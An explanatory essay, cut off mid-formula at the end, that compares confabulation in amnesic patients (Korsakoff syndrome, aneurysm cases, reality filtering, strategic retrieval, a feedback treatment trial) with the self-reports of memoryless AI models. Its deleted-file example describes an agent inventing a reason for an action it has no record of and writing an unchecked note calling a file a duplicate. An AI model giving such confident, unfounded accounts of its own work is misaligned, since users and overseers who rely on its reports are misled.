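# What confabulation in amnesic patients suggests about the self-reports of memoryless AI models

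## Amnesia, confabulation and what a stateless model can know about itself

Confabulation is a false account of one's own past, actions or situation, given without intending to deceive or knowing that it is false. Clinicians have written about it since the nineteenth century, mainly in people with amnesia, a loss of memory out of proportion to any other mental loss. It is best known in Korsakoff syndrome, a brain disease that usually follows years of heavy drinking. A patient with the syndrome who is asked "What did you do yesterday?" may give a fluent, ordinary answer. The Institut du Cerveau, a brain research institute in Paris, quotes an amnesic patient, whose diagnosis it does not state, who sincerely answered "I went to work" although he had spent the day in hospital.

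People now ask AI agents much the same question. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as commands to read, change and delete files. Suppose a user opens a new session and asks, "Why did you delete that file yesterday?" The model can immediately give a reason, although it has received nothing from yesterday's session. Its reply may sound as ordinary as the patient's. Whether the reply could be true other than by luck depends on what other information the model has.

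### What amnesia removes and what it spares

Anterograde amnesia is the failure to learn new events after the illness began, and retrograde amnesia is the failure to remember events from before it. *Looking beyond the hippocampus* notes that Korsakoff syndrome causes both. The anterograde loss can be severe. According to *Alcohol-Related Thiamine Deficiency*, patients may need weeks of practice to learn the way from their room to the hospital cafeteria, and a few minutes after a long interview they may not know that it took place.

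Korsakoff's syndrome results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), which damages structures deep in the brain, including the mammillary bodies and part of the thalamus. In *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues (2015) report that around 90 percent of thiamine deficiencies in the industrialised world are associated with alcohol abuse. They add that the retrograde memory loss typically extends back years or decades and affects the oldest memories least.

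Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a clear example of this pattern. C was 61 when he was found collapsed in the early 2000s, but he gave his age as 42 and the year as 1976. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there two days. Yet he talked fluently about his work in the Air Force 35 years before, and in a standard interview about his own life he got full marks for facts about his childhood and zero for recent facts.

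Psychologists explain such uneven losses by dividing long-term memory into kinds. Episodic memory holds particular events a person has lived through, with their place and time. Semantic memory holds general facts, and *Mathematical modeling of human memory* includes in it general knowledge about oneself, which it calls personal semantics. Procedural memory holds skills, which people show in action and find hard to put into words. Amnesia impairs episodic memory most. A patient may know his date of birth and that he went to school but be unable to remember a single day there.

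Amnesic patients can learn and retain new skills, sometimes without being able to say how they perform them. In one experiment that Oudman and colleagues review, amnesic patients, four of them with Korsakoff syndrome, practised reading mirror-written words over three days. They got faster and still had the skill 13 weeks later, though they were poor at recognising the words they had read. Another Korsakoff patient learned a procedure for squaring two-digit numbers as quickly as healthy people did, but could not state it when asked.

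The most famous demonstration of spared skill concerns H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery for epilepsy. He improved over three days at tracing a star in a mirror, with no sense of having done the task before. But *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that H.M. heard and used the instructions afresh each time, so his performance never rested on skill alone. He was given the missing knowledge at the start of every session, and language models depend on this kind of help much more completely.

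The other classic cause of confabulation is a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in a blood vessel) on the anterior communicating artery. Branches of this short vessel at the front of the brain feed the basal forebrain and parts of the frontal lobes. *Cognitive Impairments and Risk Factors After Ruptured Anterior Communicating Artery Aneurysm Treatment* lists amnesia, confabulation and personality change as the main symptoms recorded in earlier studies. The amnesia is mainly anterograde, but *Basal Forebrain Impairment* also mentions patients with some retrograde loss.

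Moscovitch's *Confabulation* includes a 1987 interview with HW, a 61-year-old patient who confabulated. HW said he had been married for about four months and had four children, the eldest 32. He laughed and said, "Not bad for 4 months!" When the interviewer asked how he had managed it, HW explained that he and his wife had adopted them. He had actually been married to the same woman for over 30 years. He agreed that his story sounded a little strange but still believed it. Moscovitch calls the four months a primary confabulation, an honest answer to a question. The adoption is a secondary confabulation, which HW produced to reconcile his first answer with what he knew about his children.

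### The definition and the four clinical forms

Clinicians define confabulation slightly differently. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, include actions as well as statements, and plans for the future as well as memories, if they unintentionally conflict with the patient's real history and situation. Some researchers also include errors about public facts. The narrower sense, a false account of oneself, is the relevant one for comparison with a model's statements about itself.

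The definition does not require the account to sound odd. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan and told the radiologist that he had come to accompany a friend. The radiologist suspected nothing, and only someone who knew why MG was there could have caught the error.

Measuring confabulation involves the same difficulty. Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016), in *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, asked patients 165 questions and checked the answers about personal events with relatives. For some questions, such as what the patient did on 13 March 1985, the correct answer was "I don't know". The researchers counted small distortions as errors and large discrepancies as confabulations, so a wrong year counted as a confabulation only if it was off by more than five years. They concede that the line is arbitrary, though their four raters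 agreed on every answer. Among the 13 patients, the most common type, at 37 percent of confabulations in the first round of testing, was a habit or other familiar matter that the patient mistook for a particular event, as in the answer "I went to work".

Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, tested a division into four forms on 29 amnesic patients.

Intrusions are the simplest form of confabulation. A patient hears a list of words, tries to recall it later and includes words that were never on it. Healthy people do this about once per test.

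Momentary confabulations are false recollections that a patient voices in reply to a question or another prompt to comment. Dalla Barba and La Corte give the example of CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome. When her doctor asked how her illness had begun, she answered that she had had a bad sore throat and could not go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. Intrusions and most momentary confabulations are provoked confabulations, which patients produce in reply to a question or a memory test.

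Fantastic confabulations are nonsensical or wildly implausible. A 34-year-old man whose brain had lost oxygen during a cardiac arrest told the Geneva staff for weeks about his missions as a spy. He said that the day before, a helicopter had landed armed soldiers in his garden to kill him. Such stories dominate popular accounts but are rare in the clinic. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that bizarre confabulations made up under 5 percent of the total in their group's studies.

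In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients confabulate without prompting and act on their confabulations. Ten of the Geneva patients met the criteria, which also require disorientation. Five of these patients repeatedly tried to leave the ward to go to work. One man believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who were both alive and visited him regularly.

These patients also confabulate in conversation, so the categories overlap, but they do not form a single scale from mild to severe. One man in the study produced 20 intrusions in the word test but was well oriented and did not act on false memories. Another, with Korsakoff syndrome, produced no intrusions, but he correctly answered only 9 of 20 questions about who and where he was, and he acted on his confabulations. Nahum and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the forms have at least partly different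 mechanisms, though researchers still dispute what those mechanisms are. Whatever they are, the difference matters to an overseer of AI agents, because a false answer to a question misleads the person who asked, whereas a false belief about one's situation can also affect what one does next.

### Lies, delusions, hallucinations and guesses

Moscovitch calls confabulation "honest lying" because the patient says something false without noticing it or intending to deceive, whereas a liar believes that what he is saying is false. *Stranger than Fiction*, which retells HW's case under the name Henry, likewise describes him as sincere when he told the untrue story that his children were adopted.

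Confabulation is harder to separate from delusion. StatPearls, an online medical reference work, treats confabulations as false memories and delusions as false beliefs, but also allows that the two may lie on one spectrum. Moscovitch finds that some deluded psychiatric patients fiercely defend an elaborate system of beliefs, while confabulating patients tend to keep or drop a story with equal indifference. But he notes that a patient who is acting on a confabulation may be very hard to divert.

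A hallucination is a false perception, such as a voice or a face that is not there. A confabulating patient may perceive the room correctly and be wrong only about how he came to be in it. Some cases are borderline, such as the patients Moscovitch mentions who are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see, and who describe in detail a visitor who does not exist. In computing, "hallucination" now means almost any false output of a language model, and whether "confabulation" would be a better word for some of those outputs is a separate dispute.

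An admitted guess differs from a confabulation only in how the speaker presents it. A patient who answers "I suppose I was at work, I usually am" draws on the same habit as one who answers "I went to work", but he is not confabulating, because he tells the listener what his answer is based on. The distinction matters for models because they can give either kind of answer.

### What reaches a model when it answers

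A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which stay fixed in ordinary use after release. The model takes in text and produces more text, piece by piece. Its context is everything it can read while producing its next output. A model is stateless if its weights do not change in use and it keeps nothing between calls except what the surrounding software puts back into its context.

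Developers ordinarily use the large commercial models this way. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for developers using its Claude models, describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". When a chat seems to continue, the model is processing the whole transcript again from the start. Anthropic also has a trial feature that stores the conversation on its own side for a short time so that developers don't have to resend it, but the model still needs the transcript in its context.

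According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can write the model's earlier replies in a transcript. A model's context can therefore contain words attributed to it that it never produced, a situation with no counterpart in clinical amnesia.

The transcript may also lack words that the model did produce. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply or use a tool, and users commonly see none of it, or only a summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a multi-step conversation in which the software carries over the inputs and outputs of each step but discards the reasoning. But OpenAI advises developers to pass the reasoning back while a model is working with tools, and its software can carry the reasoning in encrypted form. According to *Extended thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the software ignores reasoning from earlier turns for Claude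 models up to version 4.5. How much of the reasoning is kept therefore depends on the model and the developer's choices.

A bug in 2026 gave some idea of what happens when a model loses its earlier reasoning. On 26 March, Anthropic changed its programming agent, Claude Code, to clear older reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. InfoQ (2026), a software trade publication, described the bug as progressively erasing the model's own reasoning. The agent seemed "forgetful and repetitive" until a fix on 10 April, and users noticed this in its behaviour. The incident was not an experiment, and two other changes that spring also affected quality, so it cannot show how much a model's explanations suffer when its reasoning is gone.

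Finally, software can give a model persistent memory by saving text or data, such as a file of notes or a summary of past conversations, for use in later sessions. The weights don't change, and the stored material affects the model only when the software puts it into the context or the agent opens it with a tool.

A model in a new session has plenty of general knowledge and skill but, like a patient with anterograde amnesia, cannot recall recent events. The patient, however, lived through those events and failed to retain them, and he usually keeps real memories from his youth that can supply material for false ones. The model's weights hold no record of any session that took place after training ended. Within a session, though, the model has a verbatim transcript, which no human memory can match.

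### Five kinds of self-report

A self-report is any statement that a model makes about its own actions, reasons, internal states or character. Missing memory affects different kinds of self-report differently. The table separates five kinds by the evidence that could make an answer true other than by chance.

| Kind of self-report | Example question | What the model could draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Past sessions | "What did you do for me last week?" | Stored notes, summaries or logs, if the software supplies them or the agent can open them |
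| Actions in this session | "Which files have you changed?" | The tool calls and results in the transcript, as far as they are still in the context |
| Reasons | "Why did you choose that method?" | The instructions and visible text that came before the choice, and the written reasoning if the software kept it |
| Current internal states | "How sure are you of this answer?" | The network's internal activity during the present computation, if that activity shapes the report in the right way |
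| Standing character | "Do you tend to take risks?" | Dispositions that training left in the weights, if the model can report them, and descriptions of the model in its training data or context |

The surrounding software, not the model, writes the log of an agent's tool calls and their results. This log is the closest equivalent to the relatives whom Dalla Barba and colleagues consulted.

Only questions about past sessions depend wholly on an outside record. When asked for its reasons, a model can give a plausible explanation whether or not any trace of the real one remains, because its general knowledge nearly always contains some good reason for what it did. Questions about current states and standing character require a working connection between the state or disposition and the words that describe it, but no memory of events. Whether models have that connection has to be tested by experiment.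 Amnesic patients show that people, at least, can know what they are generally like, which is called trait self-knowledge, without recalling the events behind it.

### The deleted file

The user's question, "Why did you delete that file yesterday?", assumes that the file is gone, that this agent removed it, and that it had a reason. In a new session without notes, the model's context contains only the question and perhaps some standing instructions, so it cannot confirm any of these assumptions. The user may be mistaken, a colleague may have deleted the file, or the company may even have switched to a different model overnight. The model's weights do contain a lot of information about why programmers delete files. Like "I went to work", the answer "It was a leftover build file" puts a usual event in place of a particular one. It could be right, but the user would have no grounds for relying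 on it.

A sound answer here is that the model has no record of that session. If it has suitable tools, it can also offer to check the log or the project's version history. These may show when the file was deleted and which command deleted it, but they often won't show why.

Suppose the user left yesterday's session open and returns to it in the morning. The transcript contains the delete command, its result and the instruction that came before it, say a request to tidy up the project folder. The model can read the transcript and accurately report what it did, but its account of why is less reliable. Under the change that Anthropic made to Claude Code in March 2026, the software cleared older reasoning after pauses shorter than a night. The model would then have to infer its motive from the remaining text, as a colleague reading the same transcript would. If the reasoning did survive, the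 model could quote it, but written reasoning may not give the actual cause of an action.

A model that starts a new session with stored notes can repeat them and cite them as its source. But each note is itself a self-report, only as reliable as the evidence the model had when it wrote it. Suppose an agent wrote yesterday, "Deleted the old settings file, duplicate of the new one." If it never compared the two files, it had no basis for calling the old one a duplicate. Today's model has the note but not the transcript that would have shown this, so someone has to check the log for a comparison of the two files.

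## Why some amnesic patients confabulate and others do not

A patient who says he went to work yesterday, when he spent the day on the ward, has lost his memory of yesterday. But the loss alone does not explain his answer, because other patients with equally poor memories say they don't know. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, is essential for forming episodic memories. Dalla Barba and La Corte maintain that patients who have lost all of it on both sides do not confabulate, even though they are profoundly amnesic.

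The difference between amnesic patients who confabulate and those who do not looks sharper on some measures than on others. When Nahum and colleagues gave 19 amnesic patients Dalla Barba's questionnaire, all of them confabulated at least once, which healthy people normally do not do. But the number of confabulations per patient ranged from 1 to 21, and only 10 of the 29 patients in the whole study acted on their false beliefs. A theory of confabulation therefore has to explain why some patients often produce false memories, and even act on them, while others with similar memory loss seldom do.

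An explanation may also have to cover more than one disorder, as the Geneva patients suggested. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, had already found a similar split among 16 severely amnesic patients in Bern. Six were spontaneous confabulators, who acted on their false beliefs, but as a group they added no more false words in a word-list test than the other ten. One of the six, a 58-year-old woman whose aneurysm had burst, packed her suitcase one morning to go and feed her little boy, although her children were adults. She added no false words in the word-list test.

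### Filling the gaps

The oldest explanation is that patients invent memories to fill the gaps in their own. In the early 1900s, the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer wrote of patients who confabulated out of embarrassment. His contemporary Arnold Pick later suggested an automatic process, like the one that fills in the blind spot in vision. If either explanation is right, we might expect confabulators to make up answers to questions they cannot possibly answer.

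Schnider and colleagues tested whether patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory. They asked 15 questions about real people, places and rare words, such as "Where is Los Angeles?", and 15 about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Twelve healthy people answered an average of 0.8 fake questions, the amnesic patients who did not act on confabulations answered 1.1, and the five spontaneous confabulators who took the test answered 3.2. Two of those five answered no fake questions, and two others answered more than any healthy person did. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with so few patients the test could easily have missed a real difference.

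Confabulators tend to answer "I don't know" to the unanswerable questions in Dalla Barba's questionnaire, such as the one about 13 March 1985. The Spanish version, used to select patients for the trial in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017), also asks who won the World Cup in 1977, a year without a tournament. Nahum and colleagues found confabulated answers to unanswerable questions so rare that they did not analyse them separately.

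Dalla Barba takes this to refute the gap-filling theory. A patient may remember no more of yesterday than of 13 March 1985, so if memory gaps caused confabulation, questions about either day should prompt it. One difference is that "yesterday" brings a routine to mind more readily than an arbitrary date does.

Schnider's group thinks the theory explains only some confabulations. In the 2012 study, patients who explained the fake names and words also tended to confabulate on Dalla Barba's questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69 among the 15 who took both. Nahum, Schnider and their colleagues concluded that some momentary confabulations, the false recollections that patients voice in conversation, do reflect a tendency to fill gaps, whether conscious or not. But the correlation depends heavily on the 34-year-old man who believed he was a spy, because he had the highest score on both questionnaires.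 Without him, the correlation in the published scores falls to about 0.30, which in 14 patients could easily be chance.

But neither kind of question fully tests Bonhoeffer's idea. Few people would be embarrassed not to know what they did on a random date decades ago, whereas a patient may well be ashamed of not knowing what he did yesterday. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a general urge to fill gaps than against a wish to hide gaps that a healthy person would not have. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing models, calls the early gap-filling theories outdated but notes that theories about emotion and motive have regained popularity.

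Some patients confabulate even though they can still store new information. Schnider and colleagues gave patients three recognition tests, which asked whether a picture, a meaningless design or a made-up word had appeared before. About 20 other items came between appearances, too many for short-term memory to hold. Several patients, including some spontaneous confabulators, scored in the healthy range, so they had stored the information, although they could not recall a word list at will.

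### Memories that do not belong to the present

If a patient can have the right information stored and still act on something else, the fault may lie in how the brain selects among memories. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, hospitalised after an aneurysm burst, who was convinced that she worked at the clinic and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her patients. Such ideas mostly come from real experience, and hers came from her working life, but it no longer applied. Schnider attributes behaviourally spontaneous confabulation to a failure of reality filtering, his term for the brain process that checks whether an activated memory refers to the present.

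He and his colleagues devised a picture test to measure the failure. In the first run, the patient sees a series of 120 line drawings for two seconds each. Eight drawings appear six times each and 72 appear once. The patient must say whether each drawing has already appeared in this run, so the right answer is "yes" 40 times and "no" 80 times. None of the drawings were shown before the test, so any that feels familiar must be a repeat.

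In the second run, about an hour later, the patient sees the drawings again in a different order. The examiner asks him to forget the first run and report only repeats within the present one. (In the 1996 version, eight drawings that had appeared only once became the repeated ones. Later versions used the same set.) Familiarity no longer helps, because a drawing that comes up for the first time in the second run looks familiar from an hour ago, and the right answer is still "no". The patient has to sense whether the memory belongs to the current run.

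The researchers express the result as an index of temporal context confusion, or TCC:

TCC = (FP₂ ÷ Hits₂) − (FP₁ ÷ Hits₁)

Hits are repeats that the patient correctly identifies, and false positives (FP) are drawings that he wrongly calls repeats. The subscripts show the run. Dividing by hits adjusts for how well the patient recognises repeats and for any general tendency to say "yes". Subtracting the first run's result leaves only the increase in confusion. In the group's early studies, spontaneous confabulators scored 0.3 or more and everyone else scored less.

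Two made-up patients show what the index picks out.

| Invented patient | First run | Second run | TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 hits, 3 false positives (0.10) | 30 hits, 18 false positives (0.60) | 0.50 |
| B | 20 hits, 6 false positives (0.30) | 20 hits, 8 false positives (0.40) | 0.10 |

B has the poorer memory. He misses half of the repeats in both runs, but the earlier run hardly confuses him. A recognises three-quarters of the repeats and would look like the milder case after one run. But in the second run, he treats many drawings from an hour earlier as if he had just seen them. His score is in the range found in patients who try to leave the ward for work.

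In the 1996 study, all five spontaneous confabulators who took this test scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy person. The index was not significantly related to the number of false words in the word-list test. The sixth was not available, but she had failed another test of the same ability. She recognised words she had learned one hour and two hours earlier, but could not say which she had learned first.

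A high index could arise because new information leaves too weak a trace to compete with old memories, or because the trace is adequate but the brain fails to suppress the old memories. In 1999 Schnider and Radek Ptak compared six spontaneous confabulators with twelve similarly amnesic patients, using four runs with pauses of 1, 5 and 30 minutes. Weak traces should have reduced the confabulators' hits within each run, whereas failed suppression should have increased their false positives from run to run as irrelevant familiarity built up. False positives rose steeply in the confabulators but stayed steady in the other amnesic patients. Schnider infers that a healthy brain filters memories by producing a signal when one does not concern the present, and that spontaneous confabulators lack this signal.

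Recordings from healthy people suggest that the filter acts early. When a drawing appears for the first time in the second run, electrical activity over the front of the head differs within 200 to 300 milliseconds from the response to all other drawings. In the first run, the activity that distinguishes new from repeated drawings comes at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the filter operates before a person consciously recognises the memory, which would explain why his patients are so sure of themselves. Brain scans of healthy people doing the task show activity in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, where the damage in his patients also overlaps most.

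The same region is involved in learning that an expected event no longer happens. Nahum and colleagues tested this ability in their 29 patients by asking them to predict which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. After four to six correct choices, the disk failed to appear, a sign that it had moved to the other face. Spontaneous confabulators stayed with the old face 74 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the other amnesic patients. The retired psychiatrist behaved in much the same way on the ward when she kept going to see patients who were never there.

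On the picture test in the 2012 study, the spontaneous confabulators had an average TCC of 0.52 and the other patients 0.18. The groups differed clearly, but scores varied enough within each that the old cut-off of 0.3 would probably have misclassified some patients in both. A rule combining errors on the face test with delayed recall of a word list did better. It correctly classified all ten confabulators and 89 percent of the others, though the researchers worked it out on the same patients. Because the rule included delayed recall, the severity of memory loss helped to predict who acted on false beliefs, though memory loss alone may not be sufficient for confabulation.

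The best evidence that the test measures something close to the cause comes from recovery. Schnider's group followed individual patients and found that those who stopped confabulating and became oriented again also stopped making the extra false positives. But the theory does not explain false words in a list, and in the 2012 study TCC was linked to confabulated answers only when the questions were about the patient's own life and situation. Dalla Barba and La Corte also dispute the anatomy, citing patients who confabulated spontaneously without orbitofrontal damage and counting more than 20 brain regions in which lesions have accompanied some form of confabulation. Schnider replies that every known patient with a circumscribed lesion who confused reality in this way had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex or to regions directly connected with it.

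### Searching memory and checking what comes back

Moscovitch and his colleague Asaf Gilboa attribute confabulation to a failure in how people search for memories and check what they find. A cue sometimes brings the right memory to mind at once, but at other times a person has to choose where to look, compare what comes up with other knowledge and reject what does not fit. Under their strategic retrieval theory, a confabulator activates a faulty memory and then fails to reject it. Triviño and colleagues explain that, on this theory, the failure can happen early, when a wrong memory arrives with a strong feeling of rightness, or later, when the person should verify it. HW had the facts he needed to reject the idea that he had been married for four months, but he invented an adoption instead.

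The theory predicts errors that reality filtering does not. A fairy tale belongs to no particular day, so a patient who only confuses past and present should be able to retell one, while a patient who cannot search and check their memories should make mistakes. Gilboa's group asked patients who had acted on their confabulations to recount fairy tales and Bible stories, and found that they gave more wrong details than other patients. Moscovitch and Melo had earlier found the same for both historical and personal events.

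Nahum and colleagues accept these results as support for the theory but report others that fit it badly. They mention a patient with extremely severe reality confusion who did not confabulate about general knowledge. Among their own patients, the spontaneous confabulators gave more false answers than the other amnesics to questions about their own lives and situation (8.7 against 4.5 on average), but not significantly more to factual questions (1.3 against 0.5). Factual questions may be too easy a test, however, because saying what the word "bed" means requires hardly any memory search, unlike retelling a long story.

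If checking depends on the frontal lobes, patients who do badly on tests of planning and flexible thinking should confabulate more. The evidence for this is mixed. In the 2012 study, slowness at switching between two simple tasks accounted for 70 percent of the variation in confabulated answers to Dalla Barba's questionnaire. But in the 1996 study, frontal tests did not distinguish the spontaneous confabulators from equally amnesic patients. The 1996 patients who added the most false words to the list were better than the rest at producing words on request, and they recalled more correct words after a delay. Schnider and colleagues suggested that these patients searched harder and so produced more false words along with more correct ones. The 2012 study found no such relation, so this explanation remains a guess.

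The psychologist Marcia Johnson proposed a more specific failure of checking, in what is called reality monitoring. This means judging whether a memory came from an outside event or from one's own mind, for example from imagination or a dream. Fotopoulou (2005), in *Confabulation: Constructing Motivated Memories*, describes a patient she calls Dora, who dreamt that rats had come into her house and woke up screaming. The following week Dora said that there had been rats in her room the day before, and insisted it had really happened because she clearly remembered her panic. Johnson's theory fits this case well but has less support as a general explanation, because in a study by her own group a confabulating patient did no worse than non-confabulating patients on tests of where a memory came from.

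Schnider's theory can account for cases like Dora's in another way. He argues that people store their own thoughts as new memories, and that the filter normally marks whether a thought concerned reality. Without that mark, a patient who has only talked about an event may later remember it as something that happened to them.

### Losing track of personal time

Dalla Barba thinks confabulation is more than a disorder of memory, because patients also confabulate about the present and the future. His patient MB said he was looking forward to the end of a testing session because he needed to buy new clothes at the general store, which he had not managed to do the day before. He then tried to leave his hospital room, saying a taxi was waiting downstairs.

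Dalla Barba and La Corte attribute confabulation to a distortion of temporal consciousness, the form of consciousness in which people remember their own past, orient themselves in the present and foresee their own future. It differs from general knowledge about time. An amnesic patient who cannot picture any event in his own future may still give a sensible answer about what medical breakthrough the next ten years might bring. Confabulators still have temporal consciousness, but they mistake habits and repeated events for single occasions, as in "I went to work".

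Across several studies, Dalla Barba's group found confabulations about the past, present and future in 20 patients with various diseases and lesions. Reality filtering would predict the same, since without a filter any thought, including a plan, would seem to apply now. Dalla Barba's theory differs in its claim that the hippocampus is necessary for both temporal consciousness and confabulation. On his account, a patient who has wholly lost the hippocampus has no sense of a personal past or future to be wrong about. Patients confabulate when the hippocampus still works at least in part but its connections or neighbouring regions are damaged. This would explain why some of the most severe amnesics do not confabulate, and Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 confabulators, none of whom had hippocampal lesions.

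Schnider rejects the claim, writing that hippocampal damage is often absent in patients who confuse reality but can also be maximal, and that it does not prevent confabulation. One of the ten spontaneous confabulators in the 2012 study, a 39-year-old woman with brain inflammation, had lesions in both medial temporal lobes, where the hippocampus lies. But Dalla Barba's theory allows for partial damage, so her case does not settle the matter. A confabulator with no working hippocampus on either side would refute the theory, and the two researchers disagree about whether there has been one.

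Nahum and colleagues also complain that supporters of temporal theories have not proposed specific experiments to test them. They still regard reality filtering as compatible with the main idea of these theories, and the picture test can be seen as a narrow measure of one part of what Dalla Barba describes.

### Why confabulations are often flattering

The theories so far explain little about why a patient produces one false story and not another. Fotopoulou studied 13 patients with severe confabulation to find out whether motives shape the content. One of them, whom she calls Harry, told her that the president of the United States had visited his office and that they had discussed golf. Harry was pleased that he could talk with the president as an equal.

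Fotopoulou found a positive bias in the spontaneous confabulations of patients with damage on both sides of the brain, which would not be expected if confabulations were only misfiled memories. She then had patients recall emotional stories and varied whether the stories were about the patients themselves. The patients distorted the stories in self-serving ways, which neither their amnesia nor their poor performance on frontal tests could explain. In her account, damage to the orbital and medial prefrontal cortex releases emotional associations that the brain normally holds back, and these influence which memories come up. She does not claim that a motive alone is enough to make someone confabulate.

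Schnider's group tested whether emotion affects the reality filter. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) gave 19 healthy adults the two-run task with neutral and pleasant photographs. Pleasant pictures changed the brain's electrical response, but the signal that marks reality filtering was equally strong for both. This is weak evidence against Fotopoulou, because no patients took part and a filter unaffected by emotion is compatible with her view that emotion influences which memories reach it. Unpleasant confabulations are a bigger problem for a simple theory of wishful thinking. The Geneva man believed that his wife and daughter had died, and Fotopoulou's own thesis includes a case of paranoid confabulation.

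### Treating confabulation with feedback

A treatment that reduces confabulation without restoring memory would be good evidence that confabulation is separable from memory loss. Triviño and colleagues tried one at a hospital in Granada, Spain, on 20 patients who had been confabulating for at least three months. All of them acted on their confabulations, and those who could walk tried to leave or go to work. Ten received treatment for three weeks while the other ten waited. The allocation was not random. At first the researchers assigned patients in sequence, but some on the waiting list left hospital before their turn came, so they then put people from the city on the waiting list and people from other towns and villages in the treatment group.

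In each of nine treatment sessions, the patient learned 12 items, such as words, news stories or photographs from his own life, and tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. He also had to say whether he had seen, heard or imagined each item and whether it came from himself or the therapist. After each attempt, the therapist went through every error and showed him the original material again, so that he could not doubt the correction. She also told him to think before answering and that giving no answer was better than guessing.

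The researchers measured the results in three sessions before the three weeks of treatment and three after. These sessions included no feedback and used material that had not appeared in the treatment. The figures are average totals per patient.

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
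| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Five of the waiting patients later received the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0. Relatives and therapists reported that after treatment only one of the ten treated patients still acted on confabulations in daily life, and only occasionally, while all ten waiting patients continued to do so.

Memory in general did not recover. On a separate test, the 15 patients who eventually had treatment tried to recall a 16-word list after a long delay. They recalled 1.9 words on average before treatment and 2.1 after it. But the number of false words they added in free recall fell from 11.8 to 5.4. Triviño and colleagues argue that three weeks of practice could not have rebuilt brain processes that the injury had destroyed. They infer that these patients had kept the ability to check their memories but were not using it, because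 nothing made them doubt what came to mind.

Better monitoring plausibly explains part of the improvement, but it cannot explain all of it. If the patients had only learned to reject doubtful memories, they would have left more questions unanswered, and they did not. Their correct answers on the trial's material nearly doubled, perhaps because the sessions also taught them to pay closer attention while learning. Guesses were counted as confabulations, and the therapist had told the treated patients not to guess. The therapist also knew who was in which group, and the waiting patients received no comparable attention, so part of the benefit may have come from regular contact with her. The trial excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, so it provides little evidence about typical Korsakoff patients.

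The outcome casts doubt on the idea that a failed early filter makes confabulation inevitable. Either the treated patients' filters were weakened but not destroyed, or later, conscious checks made up for the filter's failure. Schnider's picture test could have helped decide between these possibilities, but Triviño and colleagues did not use it.

### Where the theories agree

In all the modern theories, confabulation requires a second failure besides memory loss, in how the brain selects a memory, places it in time or checks it. The theories differ on which of these fails and how early. *Confabulations (II)* favours the latest version of strategic retrieval as a framework that can include elements of the others, whereas Schnider's group thinks different forms of confabulation have different causes. The results of the word-list and picture tests support Schnider's group on this point.

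Researchers also widely agree that patients build most confabulations from their own habits and real experiences, even if motives influence which ones they use. A false memory feels as right to the patient as a true one, so he has no reason to look for a mistake, and his confidence does not indicate whether he is correct. However, Triviño and colleagues report that after treatment their patients were more aware of their poor memories and expressed little certainty in the few confabulations they still produced.

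## Do the clinical explanations apply to language models?

On the modern theories, patients confabulate only when a second failure accompanies their memory loss. A similar explanation of a model's false accounts of itself therefore needs both a missing record and a faulty check. The argument goes like this:

1. The model has no record of what the user is asking about.
2. A system that produces fluent, plausible text will supply an answer unless something stops it.
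3. In language models, the thing that should stop it is unreliable.
4. So a model's account of itself can be false and still sound sincere.

In *Introduction*, the philosopher Hirstein gives an account of confabulation with the same structure. First a memory or perceptual system fails. Then "a second line of defense", the brain processes that test memories and perceptions, must fail too, because a person with only the first problem would admit it and seek help. Hirstein applies this account to patients with amnesia, paralysed patients who deny their paralysis, and blind patients who insist they can see. Because it covers so many disorders, it includes little detail about any particular brain mechanism, which makes it easier to extend to a machine than Schnider's theory or Dalla Barba's.

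### Two kinds of missing record

The first premise is true of any past session for which the software supplies no notes or logs.

However, most research on why models make things up concerns public facts, not the model's own past. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, note that a model's "memory gaps" come from limits in its training data or in what its weights encode, not from missing traces of events. A model may have learned an obscure athlete's birthday badly, but it has learned nothing about yesterday's session. The evidence for the next two premises comes mainly from questions about subjects such as people and films, so it may not fully apply to questions about what the model did.

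### Why models guess

Models learn to produce false statements even from true text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and sorting valid statements from invalid ones. If a model's probabilities cannot separate a person's real birthday from the other dates, the model cannot reliably produce the real one. For a model fresh from its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, they show that

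error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid statements ÷ invalid statements) − δ

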